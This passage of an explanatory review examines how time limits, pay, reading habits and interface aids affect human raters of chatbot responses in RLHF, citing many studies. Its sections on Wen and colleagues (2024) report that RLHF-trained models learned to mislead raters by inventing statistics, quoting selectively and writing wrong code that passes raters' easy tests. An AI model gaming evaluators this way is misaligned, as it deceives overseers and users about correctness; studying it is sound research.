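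Many of the published time limits look tight. In 2023, Bloomberg obtained instructions that gave people rating Google's chatbot Bard as little as three minutes for some tasks (OSNews, *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*). Under the same instructions, raters did not need to do a rigorous fact check, even though one example concerned doses of a blood pressure drug (Popular Science, *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*). A Guardian report, reposted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater whose time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. Google told the newspaper that raters help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models (Futurism, *AI Grunt Work*).

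Complaints about time go beyond Google. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, finds that more than half of those given an estimated time per task think it is often too short for accurate work. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an anonymous contractor for a leading AI lab says that the client slashed the time per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Researchers also set limits: *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked its legal experts to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, even if they felt they needed longer, and some evaluations came with documents of over 100 pages.

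### How a deadline can shift weight

A rater can see within seconds that a response is long, well formatted or confident, but may need minutes to find out that a date is wrong. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) timed people who rated answers about climate change and found that they generally spent longer on accuracy and similar qualities than on presentation. They also gave high ratings faster than low ones. This was partly because low ratings required them to point out specific problems, but the pattern also held among ratings without that requirement. A rater in a hurry can therefore save time by approving the response.

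The first section's example of a correct but plain response A and a wrong but polished response B shows what this could do to a reward model. Suppose that raters need between 2 and 10 minutes to find B's error, with their times spread evenly over that range, and that each rater keeps looking until they find it or run out of time. As before, raters value correctness at 2 points and polish at 1, and the reward model has already learned the value of polish.

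| Time limit | Raters who find the error | A wins | Value the reward model gives correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 27% | 0 |
| 2 minutes | 0% | 27% | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 38% | 44% | 0.77 |
| 7 minutes | 63% | 56% | 1.23 |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 73% | 2.00 |

Raising the time limit from five minutes to seven changes the majority label, but raising it from one minute to two changes nothing, because nobody can finish the check in two minutes.

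Paying raters per item also pressures them to work quickly, even without a time limit. At 50 cents per judgment, a rater who takes one minute earns $30 an hour, while one who takes four minutes earns $7.50.

Paying a bonus for correct answers only partly solves this. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, to discourage guessing. They calculated that someone who took 90 seconds per question and got 65% right would earn $16.40 an hour. But someone who guessed between the two options in 30 seconds would earn $42 an hour. The researchers made guessing a bad strategy by also mixing in easy questions and removing anyone who got fewer than 60% of them right. A bonus is also harder to arrange for preference data, where there is often no correct answer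 to reward.

Few experiments test the effect of pay itself. *Enhancing Big Data in the Social Sciences with Crowdsourcing* (2016) reports high accuracy from workers paid per task, but the experiment varied their instructions, not how they were paid, so it can't show whether hourly pay would have made them more careful.

### Raters with three minutes and ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing raters. It used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a small Llama model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers saw the passage, both options and the argument, and had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second,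 ten students with programming experience were given a program they could run and had 10 minutes to decide whether it was correct.

The raters judged responses to 250 questions per task, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct judgments. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other using a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). For programs, they had too little human data to train a reward model, so they used a simple automatic check designed to imitate how their raters tested code.

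| Reward used in training | False positive rate, before → after | All wrong judgments, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, automatic check | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters approved of the trained models' responses more often (by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points), but the responses were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

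The false positive rates come from roughly 100 questions per task that the model got wrong both before and after training. That is enough to establish increases of 18 to 24 points. But the result for programs depends on only ten raters and is barely significant when the test compares each rater's error rates before and after training (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for both versions of the question task).

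Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, so a rater could reject them without checking the passage. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, but they invented evidence, quoted it selectively, or made subtler mistakes in reasoning. Raters had time to read only about a fifth of the passage, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full at 250 words per minute. Wrong programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for first. Training had therefore mainly removed the signs of error that raters could spot quickly.

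### What the deadline can and cannot explain

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit. Raters had 3 minutes per question or 10 per program both before and after RLHF, so the limit alone can't explain why they made more mistakes afterwards. The raters didn't try less hard either. They used the full 3 minutes on questions for both models and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

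When the researchers rewarded the model only for being correct, the false positive rate rose much less under the same time limits. But the study can't rule out that raters with half an hour would have caught most of the errors in every version.

The study by Wen and colleagues also can't show that deadlines corrupt a reward model, because none of the human judgments used for training came with a deadline. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from an earlier study that told people to do their best without time constraints. The false positive rate still rose by 24.1 points, about the same as with Arena votes (23.5 points). Visitors to Arena have no deadline either, though Wen and colleagues suspect that they often spend only about a minute on a vote. Removing the deadline evidently does not ensure that people check carefully enough, or that a reward model learns to reward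 correctness.

### Experiments that change the time limit

No published experiment appears to have varied the time limit on judgments used to train a reward model. The closest evidence comes from other judging tasks.

Parrish and colleagues used passages from the same collection as Wen and colleagues. Raters saw a question with two possible answers, sometimes with a short argument and quotations for each, and could search the passage. In pilot rounds, they had 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and the limit made virtually no difference to their accuracy. The limit varied partly from one round to the next, so practice may have affected the comparison. Even so, the result fits the first two rows of the made-up example, since two minutes is far too short to read a passage that long.

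In the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, every 10 extra words in an argument raised the chance that raters chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, and every extra quotation raised it by 4.2. Correct and incorrect arguments did not differ significantly in length, so raters were rewarding length even though it did not indicate which answer was right. The researchers did not report whether these effects were smaller for raters who had more time.

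Shorter time limits can even improve judgments. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers judge whether documents were relevant to a search query, with and without time limits. Limits improved agreement with expert judgments, which was highest when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document. A quick look usually shows whether a document is on topic, so workers may have lost little by reading less, and the limit may have kept them focused. The result may not apply when raters must check every claim in a document, which requires closer reading.

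The clearest evidence that time pressure hurts some judgments more than others comes from *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned 30 people to see each picture of a dog for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds and name the breed. Average accuracy was 88%, 98% and 96%, respectively. For the 16 pictures in which the dog looked small, it was 69%, 95% and 88%. The shortest limit therefore reduced accuracy far more when the important detail was hard to see. The longest limit did not improve accuracy further, perhaps because people could not answer early and got bored.

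Lim and colleagues recommend combining time limits with majority votes. Three people saw each picture of a dog for 0.1 seconds, and at least two of them agreed on the breed for only 161 of the 250 pictures. When they did agree, they were right 99.6% of the time. Majority votes are unlikely to work as well for AI responses, because raters who miss a factual error tend to make the same mistake, whereas people who misidentify a dog can choose among nine wrong breeds and so are less likely to agree on a wrong answer.

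Observing who takes longer is less informative, because slow raters may be careful, confused or distracted. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) finds that both unusually fast and unusually slow crowdworkers tend to be less accurate. In a video-labelling study, *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers who took longer found slightly more of what was in the videos (a correlation of 0.227), but their labels were hardly more likely to be correct (0.036).

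A developer could also set a minimum time, but raters might wait it out. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) asked crowdworkers about this, and its answer options included thinking longer and doing other things until the time was up. Giving raters something to do with the time seems more promising. In the study of long answers mentioned earlier, raters who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took only 9% longer than those who only chose a winner. The study's tentative explanation is that choosing already required most of the same careful reading.

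### Response time as a sign of preference strength

Some researchers use raters' response times as data. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) notes, so speed could indicate how strong a preference is without an extra question.

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. In the version used by *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the evidence drifts at a speed equal to the difference v between the two responses' rewards, and the thresholds are at ½ and −½. This gives

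P(rater picks the better response) = σ(v), and average decision time = tanh(v/2) / (2v).

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The second adds information when preferences are strong. If v rises from 3 to 6, the chance of picking the better response rises only from 95% to 99.8%, which is hard to detect with a few raters. The average decision time falls by almost half, from 0.15 to 0.08 in the model's units. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a reward model that sees only a new group's choices can't always adapt to that group's preferences, but one that also sees response times can. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops a loss function that combines choices with response times and limits the harm from errors in modelling the times.

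*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each rater's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to predict a larger gap between the two responses when the rater chose faster. Each rater's times are compared only with their own, so that a quick reader isn't mistaken for someone with strong opinions. With simulated choices and times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61% to 83% as much data. But it performed poorly on MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. The researchers suspect that the recorded times were too noisy because they included the time workers spent answering extra questions and writing out their reasons.

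Agreement between raters was a better signal. Using it to rank the comparisons raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test described earlier, by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Using the preference strength that raters stated added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

Hidden errors in responses create a more basic problem. Suppose raters who miss an error in B choose B after one minute, while those who find it take six minutes and choose A. A method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences would conclude that B's supporters have the stronger preference. In the previous section's example, asking raters how strong their preference was had the opposite effect, because those who had seen the error called A much better. Response time is therefore safest as a measure of strength when neither response contains anything that takes long to check.

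Deadlines and cheating make the time a rater takes even less informative. Wen and colleagues' readers used the full 3 minutes for both models, so their times varied little. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, an article in International Business Times Australia, reports that reviewers treat unusually fast work by contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers as a possible sign of AI use. The article also quotes a contractor who admits to sometimes choosing at random, which is also fast but expresses no preference.

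### Do quick judgments reflect what users want?

One might object that users rarely spend 15 minutes checking a chatbot's answer, so quick judgments may predict what users will like better than slow ones do. A rater who spends that long may also penalise small flaws that no user would notice or mind.

Quick judgments can be reasonable in matters of taste, since a rater who is bored by a story after a minute may have nothing further to check. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. One rater was notably fast but kept a steady pace, and the researchers kept that rater's answers as a legitimate part of the range of human preferences.

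The argument is much weaker for factual answers. Someone who asks about a drug dose wants the correct dose, and their first reaction to the answer is poor evidence of whether they got it. They may find out only later, if at all. Wen and colleagues also came close to testing this directly in their Arena experiment, where they trained a model on the votes of ordinary users. People approved of the model's answers 9.4 points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate.

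A developer who wants to measure both can ask about tone or enjoyment separately from accuracy, with a short time limit for the first and a longer one for accuracy. The longer limit should depend on how long raters take to check a response for errors, which the developer could measure in a pilot with planted errors.

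## Reducing the reading needed to compare long responses

Giving raters more time helps only if they spend it reading. A developer can also change the display so that comparing responses takes less reading. HelpSteer2 did this by cutting the number of responses per prompt from four to two, though each response may still be hundreds of words long.

According to *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a rater has to read the conversation and both responses, find the parts that correspond, decide which response is better on each difference, and combine these judgments into one choice. The rater also has to remember the first response while reading the second.

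A rater who stops reading before reaching an error can't penalise it, but can still see length and formatting at a glance, so these can influence the rating at the expense of accuracy. By the end of the second response, the rater may remember a general impression of the first but few of its details, which favours polish over details such as a correct date. When the rater matches the two texts, omissions are the easiest differences to miss. To notice that response B leaves out a side effect, the rater has to remember it from response A and search all of B for it. A rater who has found five small points in favour of a response and one serious point against it may also just count the points instead of weighing their importance.

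Suppose the polished but wrong response from the first section has its error in the last paragraph. If half the raters read that far and 60% of those recognise the error, 30% of all raters notice it. In the first section, the wrong response won most of the judgments when 30% of raters noticed the error.

### What raters look at

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to record where 59 crowdworkers looked while they questioned chatbots and judged the answers. In 695 comparisons, two answers appeared side by side in boxes that scrolled if the text was too long.

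People paid most attention to the early part of an answer, and they spent a larger share of their time there when the answer was longer. They concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but focused a little further into the left-hand one and read it faster. Some people read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all, even though the team had already removed 24 workers whose gaze records and written summaries suggested little effort.

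The further people read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. Chang and colleagues think that people keep reading answers they like. Reading further could also make people prefer an answer, since they can't give credit for good points they never reach. A model that used mouse and gaze records of people's reading predicted 64% of choices, compared with about 55% for reward models that used only the text.

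These reading habits can also influence a trained model. Chang and colleagues trained eight small models on preferences predicted mainly from mouse movements. The models' answers, as scored by GPT-4.1 mini, improved by 0.35 points on a 10-point scale, compared with 0.12 when a text-only reward model supplied the preferences. The answers also became about 11% shorter, so the predicted preferences did not simply reward length. Adding webcam gaze data reduced the improvement to 0.19, perhaps because the tracking is imprecise.

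Laboratory eye trackers are more precise, but the best study using them had people read short texts. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people who read two responses one after the other and then chose between them. The responses averaged 58 words, and people's eyes never rested on about half of the words. Readers can often take in short words without looking straight at them, so this doesn't prove carelessness.

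People spent slightly more time per word on the rejected responses than on the preferred ones. However, the "preferred" and "rejected" labels came from the original dataset, not from the people in the laboratory. The preferred responses were also longer, so people may just have read the shorter texts more closely.

### Length as a shortcut

*JudgmentBench* provides the most direct test of how much length sways raters. Lawyers compared legal documents that an AI model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and the lawyers preferred it 66.9% of the time.

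The researchers then asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat some comparisons with a new version of the weaker document. If the old version had been 400 words shorter than the better document, the new one was about 400 words longer. In 300 repeated comparisons, the lawyers preferred the better document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would prefer the better document 57% of the time (the average of the two figures) when the lengths are equal. About two-thirds of its original advantage over chance would then be due to length. This estimate is rough, since the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 41 points. The effect of length also isn't necessarily all bias, because the longer version may have contained more useful analysis.

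How much the documents differed in length hardly mattered. The lawyers preferred the better document in 64.0% of the original pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest. One would expect this if they noticed which document was longer without taking in much of the extra text. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, long enough to read about 480 words at 250 words per minute, and in half the pairs the lengths differed by about 600 words or more. In later comparisons, however, the lawyers had already seen at least one of the documents, because they compared the same three documents in all three pairings.

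Evidence from medicine is harder to interpret. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians, who tended to choose the longer response. Among short responses, the AI models that clinicians preferred also tended to get higher accuracy ratings (a correlation of 0.62), but among long responses there was almost no relationship (0.01).

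Raters seem to give accuracy less weight when there is more to read. But the correlations come from only about a dozen models, which the clinicians had tested on different cases. Long responses also failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones (50% against 24%), possibly because the cases were harder.

The individual judgments are more reassuring, since clinicians chose a response they had rated less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons. In another 37%, they rated the two responses equally accurate, so they must have chosen on other grounds. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call the first three surface features, which seems wrong for completeness, because leaving out a warning can harm a patient. The ratings also don't account for errors that the clinicians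 missed.

Other datasets show a much weaker preference for length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones. In a test on long answers from *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with people's choices in 419 cases. In 248 of those cases, people had picked the shorter answer and GPT-4o the longer one. The preference may be stronger for legal documents because they take much more effort to read, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

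There is less evidence on formatting. Chang and colleagues randomly chose when to tell their chatbots to use bullet points, and this instruction did not help predict which answer people preferred. With 695 comparisons, they could have missed a small effect.

### Highlighting words and judging clause by clause

The simplest reading aids help raters find text. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tested one with six trained raters at Google. When a rater selected a word, the interface highlighted every occurrence of it in the article and its summaries.

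Agreement between raters fell from a kappa of 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one, and judgments took longer. This is weak evidence about the effect of highlighting, because the task changed at the same time. Raters had previously picked the best of five summaries, but now ranked as many of the top ones as they wanted. They also had six months of experience with the old interface. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 judgments.

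All six raters said that the highlighting tool was useful, but one never used it, and another selected 509 of the 1,836 highlighted words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that raters felt they had to praise their employer's new interface. About 64% of the selected words were nouns, so the tool mainly helped raters check whether a summary mentioned the right people and things. A summary can mention them and still be wrong about who did what to whom.

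People who grade students' written answers also have a lot to read. In *Can AI Assistance Aid in the Grading of Handwritten Answer Sheets?* (2024), an AI system highlighted keywords in students' answers, which cut grading time by about 31% on average. The highlighting saved no time on questions where the logic of the answer mattered more than its keywords.

Another approach is to divide the text into parts and have raters judge each one. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles. Raters either gave the whole summary one score for faithfulness to its source, or marked each clause as supported or unsupported, with the marks averaged into a score. With clause-by-clause marking, the typical spread between raters' scores fell from 14.0 to 7.8 on a 100-point scale, and from 18.5 to 6.8 for the story summaries alone.

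Part of this is automatic, since an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single score. The two methods also used different raters for the story summaries. Still, both methods ranked the systems that wrote the summaries in the same order, so judging by clause apparently reduced noise without changing the overall result.

Judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries almost as well as judging all of them, with a correlation of 0.89. That could save a lot of work when a developer wants to know how accurate a system is on average. It is riskier for choosing between two responses, because the one serious error may be in the half that raters didn't judge.

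The method has two further weaknesses for preference data. It gives every clause equal weight, so an error about a character's hair colour counts as much as an error about who the murderer is. It also can't detect omissions, because a missing point has no clause to mark.

### Splitting, fading and linking claims

DxHF, the interface built by Shi and colleagues, combines these ideas for pairwise comparisons. The rater first sees two ordinary responses and can press a button to open lists of their claims. The lists take three steps to produce:

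1. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each. A sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them. GPT-4 has instructions to keep to the original words, though it sometimes changes a few.
2. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface prints the less relevant ones in lighter grey. The claims stay in their original order unless the rater sorts them by relevance.
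3. The system finds claims with similar meanings in the two responses and joins them with a line and a keyword. Pointing at a claim highlights the claims linked to it.

Raters can use the shading to decide where to read closely, and the links help them match claims between the two responses. The links should also make contradictions easier to spot, because conflicting statements about the same thing are often worded alike. A claim without a link may be a point that the other response left out. Neither the shading nor the links show whether a claim is true.

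In the main experiment, 160 people recruited online made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display, using ten pairs of responses in all. For each pair, they chose the response they found more helpful and rated their certainty. Their choices matched the reference labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.03).

Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF than with the ordinary display, partly because people were learning to use it. The extra time might explain some of the improvement, since no group spent an extra 18 seconds on the ordinary display.

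The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 of 160 participants who remained after Shi and colleagues excluded those who gave the highest certainty rating. The larger gain therefore describes most of the sample, not an unsure minority. DxHF may also have affected certainty, as some participants said it made them more confident, so dividing people by how certain they felt afterwards is a weak test of whom it helps.

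Shi and colleagues also ran a simulation, in which an AI model scored the responses and a formula added random error to its choices. Claim lists helped most when the choices were very random. This may be because the simulation adds up the claims' scores, which widens the gap between responses. Suppose that two responses score 0.8 and 0.7 as whole texts. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the better one is chosen σ(0.1) = 52% of the time. If each response is split into ten claims with those same scores, the totals are 8 and 7, and the better one is chosen σ(1) = 73% of the time, even though the judgments are no better. The published formula adds up the scores, but the accompanying text calls the result an average, which would not have this problem.

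A smaller experiment tested the features separately. Each of 36 people made three comparisons with the full interface, three without links and three without shading.

| Version | Agreement with reference labels | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 66.7% | 4.31 |
| Without links | 65.7% | 3.94 |
| Without shading | 63.0% | 3.81 |

With 108 comparisons per version, people judged one more comparison correctly with the full interface than with the version without links, and four more than with the version without shading. They found the full version more useful, but its accuracy advantage could easily be chance. The experiment had no version with claim lists alone, so it can't show how much splitting the text contributes.

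### What agreement with the labels can show

The reference labels come from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Crowdworkers produced them by comparing whole responses in an ordinary interface, the method DxHF is supposed to improve on. If those labels identify the better response 75% of the time, a perfect rater would score only 75% and would lose points for catching errors the original raters missed.

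The result therefore shows that people using DxHF agreed more often with earlier raters, most likely because DxHF reduced random errors. A large change in what people valued would probably have lowered this agreement, so the result is also mild evidence against such a change, at least on these ten pairs.

Those pairs were unusually suitable for claim lists. Shi and colleagues left out responses of fewer than five sentences, pairs that differed by more than 30 words, and questions that needed specialist knowledge. Excluding pairs of unequal length prevented length from deciding the choice, but it also removed the cases in which raters might most need help. The five-sentence minimum still allowed fairly short responses. With only ten pairs, a few unusual ones could have produced much of the gain.

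Shi and colleagues did not train a reward model on the choices. If raters' choices on every pair matched the average, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest with a reward gap of 0.47 for the ordinary display and 0.68 for DxHF, so the reward model would favour the same responses somewhat more strongly with DxHF. But the preferred response could change on some pairs without this being visible in the average, and those pairs are needed to tell whether raters give some features more weight when they read claim lists.

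### Countable facts and the influence of the AI

A claim list removes headings, bullet points and much of the writer's tone. This helps if a confident style would distract raters from a wrong answer, but not if tone is important to the task, as in a condolence letter. Shi and colleagues say that DxHF suits factual and task-oriented comparisons, but is a poor fit for judging the coherence, tone or style of a whole text. One participant warned that raters might analyse the parts of a response without reading it as a whole.

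A list of claims can also make some factual qualities harder to judge. In an argument, every claim can be true even though the conclusion doesn't follow. The list can also separate a qualification from the statement it limits. If a response says that a drug is safe except for people with kidney disease, the list might give the drug's safety and the exception as separate claims, and a rater who skims could notice only the first.

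Raters could also start rewarding the number of claims instead of length, because a response with 30 claims looks more substantial than one with 18. The main experiment could not detect this, since both responses in each pair were about equally long. A developer who wants to use claim lists should test whether they make raters prefer a response padded with true but useless claims.

The relevance scores give the AI a more direct influence. Important information can score low on relevance to the question. For example, a warning about alcohol may be only loosely related to a question about the dose of a medicine, so the interface might print it in pale grey. Collecting more judgments would not help, because every rater would see the same pale text. Shi and colleagues recognise that the AI could introduce its own bias, and they keep the original responses available, but this helps only if raters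 go back to them.

*UniSumEval* (2024) takes a similar risk with long source documents by highlighting the 30% of sentences most similar to the claim a rater is checking. Its raters agreed well even on long texts, but raters who all read the same highlighted sentences may agree while missing important evidence elsewhere. A false claim may also have no matching sentence in the source, and Krishna and colleagues found that pointing raters to matching sentences helped only when a summary was mostly correct or closely copied its source.

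An AI aid can also change how much raters report. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), an AI system marked possible errors before people judged the translations. Raters took 52 seconds per passage instead of 58, and the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, which implies they marked about twice as many errors per passage. In one part of the test, they accepted 84% of the AI's suggestions. They noticed clearly wrong suggestions, but a plausible mistake would be harder to catch without checking the translation independently.

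## Giving raters tools to check facts and code

Claim lists and highlighting help raters find a statement, but they don't show whether it is true. Raters need something from outside the response to check that, such as a search engine, a set of sources, a way to run code, or an AI model that has already looked for errors. These aids leave very different amounts of judgment to the rater. A rater with a search engine has to decide what to look up, which pages to trust and what follows from them, while one who sees an AI verdict only has to accept or reject it.

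### Permission to search the web

The easiest aid to provide is an instruction, like the one in the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines to search the internet when unsure. Searching can expose wrong dates, names and figures, because raters can compare them with a reliable page. It does little to reveal omissions or bad reasoning. The instruction also works only if raters doubt the claims that are false. A confident tone could stop a rater from looking up a false claim, and a rater may think a true but obscure claim is invented if a quick search finds nothing.

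In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured how accurately people check facts when they can use the web. Trained fact-checkers first established whether each of 1,918 sentences from a Google chatbot's answers to real users was accurate. Then 475 people recruited online did their own research and judged the sentences. They were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five judgments per sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

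These people had favourable conditions. They had completed a tutorial and a quiz, the researchers had asked them to put quality before quantity, and they checked only one sentence at a time. A rater who compares two long responses may have dozens of sentences to check. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had to check whole responses, missed most of the factual errors despite instructions to use Wikipedia or Google. Neither result shows how many mistakes came from people who never searched and how many from people who searched but drew the wrong conclusion.

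### Supplied sources

A developer can save raters from having to search for evidence by putting sources on the screen. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 80 crowdworkers in five groups. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and deliberately made them hard to verify. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs were right 73% of the time and took about two and a half minutes per claim.

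Sources expose errors only if they contain the relevant facts. The ten paragraphs included all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people were much less accurate on the rest. Some people also treated a claim as supported because nothing in the paragraphs contradicted it. One participant found only a couple of Bee Gees tours in the paragraphs and no mention of eleven, but still judged true the false claim that the band went on tour eleven times.

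Jain and colleagues tried giving people sources for harder material. They had trained an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. Its confidence was 62% or less for 280 sentences. They then gave different groups of people different parts of the checker's output, and all the groups could still search for themselves.

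On these 280 sentences, people with no AI help were right 67.3% of the time. People who saw the checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time (p = 0.023). People who saw only the search results were right 68.7% of the time. The selection of quotations therefore seems to have mattered most, although the difference between 73.3% and 68.7% could be chance. Selecting quotations also gives the AI some influence over raters, who may never look for evidence that it left out.

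### Citations that win votes without supporting the claim

Responses can also include their own sources. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,600 votes from people who asked two anonymous chatbots with web search their own questions. The answers included clickable citations. For about 800 of the conversations, an AI model read the cited pages and labelled each one as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim it was attached to.

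The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. In both cases, a lead of one unit on the study's normalised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters seem to have rewarded citations almost regardless of whether they supported the claim.

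These correlations may reflect answer length, since voters preferred longer answers, and longer answers make more claims and so have room for more citations of every kind. A vote for an answer with an irrelevant citation also doesn't necessarily reward an error, because the cited claim may still be true. But a reward model trained on such votes would probably learn little preference for relevant citations over irrelevant ones, which are easier to produce.

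In an example from Wen and colleagues, a question-answering model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing after RLHF by inventing statistics and presenting them as quotations. The rater agreed and gave the statistics as a reason, although the rater could have checked the source passage.

One remedy is to hide the citations, as Miroyan and colleagues did when they entered a chatbot with web search in a general chat contest and wanted to keep citations from biasing the votes. But hiding them also removes the rater's quickest way to check a claim. Showing the cited passage next to the claim might work better, since the rater could quickly see whether the two are about the same thing.

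### Running code

Running a program exposes crashes and wrong outputs, but only for the inputs the rater tries. Suppose a faulty program fails on 10% of possible inputs. Two random tests would catch the fault 19% of the time, and 34 would catch it 97% of the time. If the program fails only on very large numbers, tests with small numbers will never reveal the fault.

Wen and colleagues' programming raters could write their own tests and run the code. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The benchmark that supplied the problems has 34 tests per problem on average, written by people with no time limit.

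The researchers based their automatic training reward on this habit. A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests, and 0 otherwise. Raters' judgments correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with the programs' true correctness (0.49), though the two measures overlap because a correct program also passes the easy tests. Different raters' judgments correlated with each other at 0.63, so the two-test check predicted a rater's judgment almost as well as another rater's judgment did.

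The trained model learned to write programs that satisfied this kind of check. Some of its wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before, but it passed all of the rater's tests and the earlier program did not. The code also became harder to read, which made raters depend more on their tests. These changes help explain the rise in false positives described earlier.

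A developer could give raters difficult, ready-to-run tests instead of leaving them to write their own. Wen and colleagues did not try this, but it addresses the weakness they found. It would not help raters find faults that ordinary tests don't cover, such as poor security.

### Criticism written by an AI model

AI-written criticism can reveal such faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on problems in code. In one example, a program was meant to open files only from a particular folder, and it checked this by comparing the start of the file's address with the folder's name. CriticGPT commented that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A rater who tested the program with one file inside the folder and one clearly outside it would have missed the fault.

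To train the critic, OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and described what they had done. The people who later rated the criticisms therefore had something specific to look for. On new code with inserted bugs, the critic caught many more of them than contractors did, though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

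The researchers also had contractors start from the critic's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. These reviews covered serious problems about as completely as the critic's own reviews, and much more completely than reviews by contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's reviews but more than the reviews by contractors alone, so contractors removed only some of the critic's false alarms.

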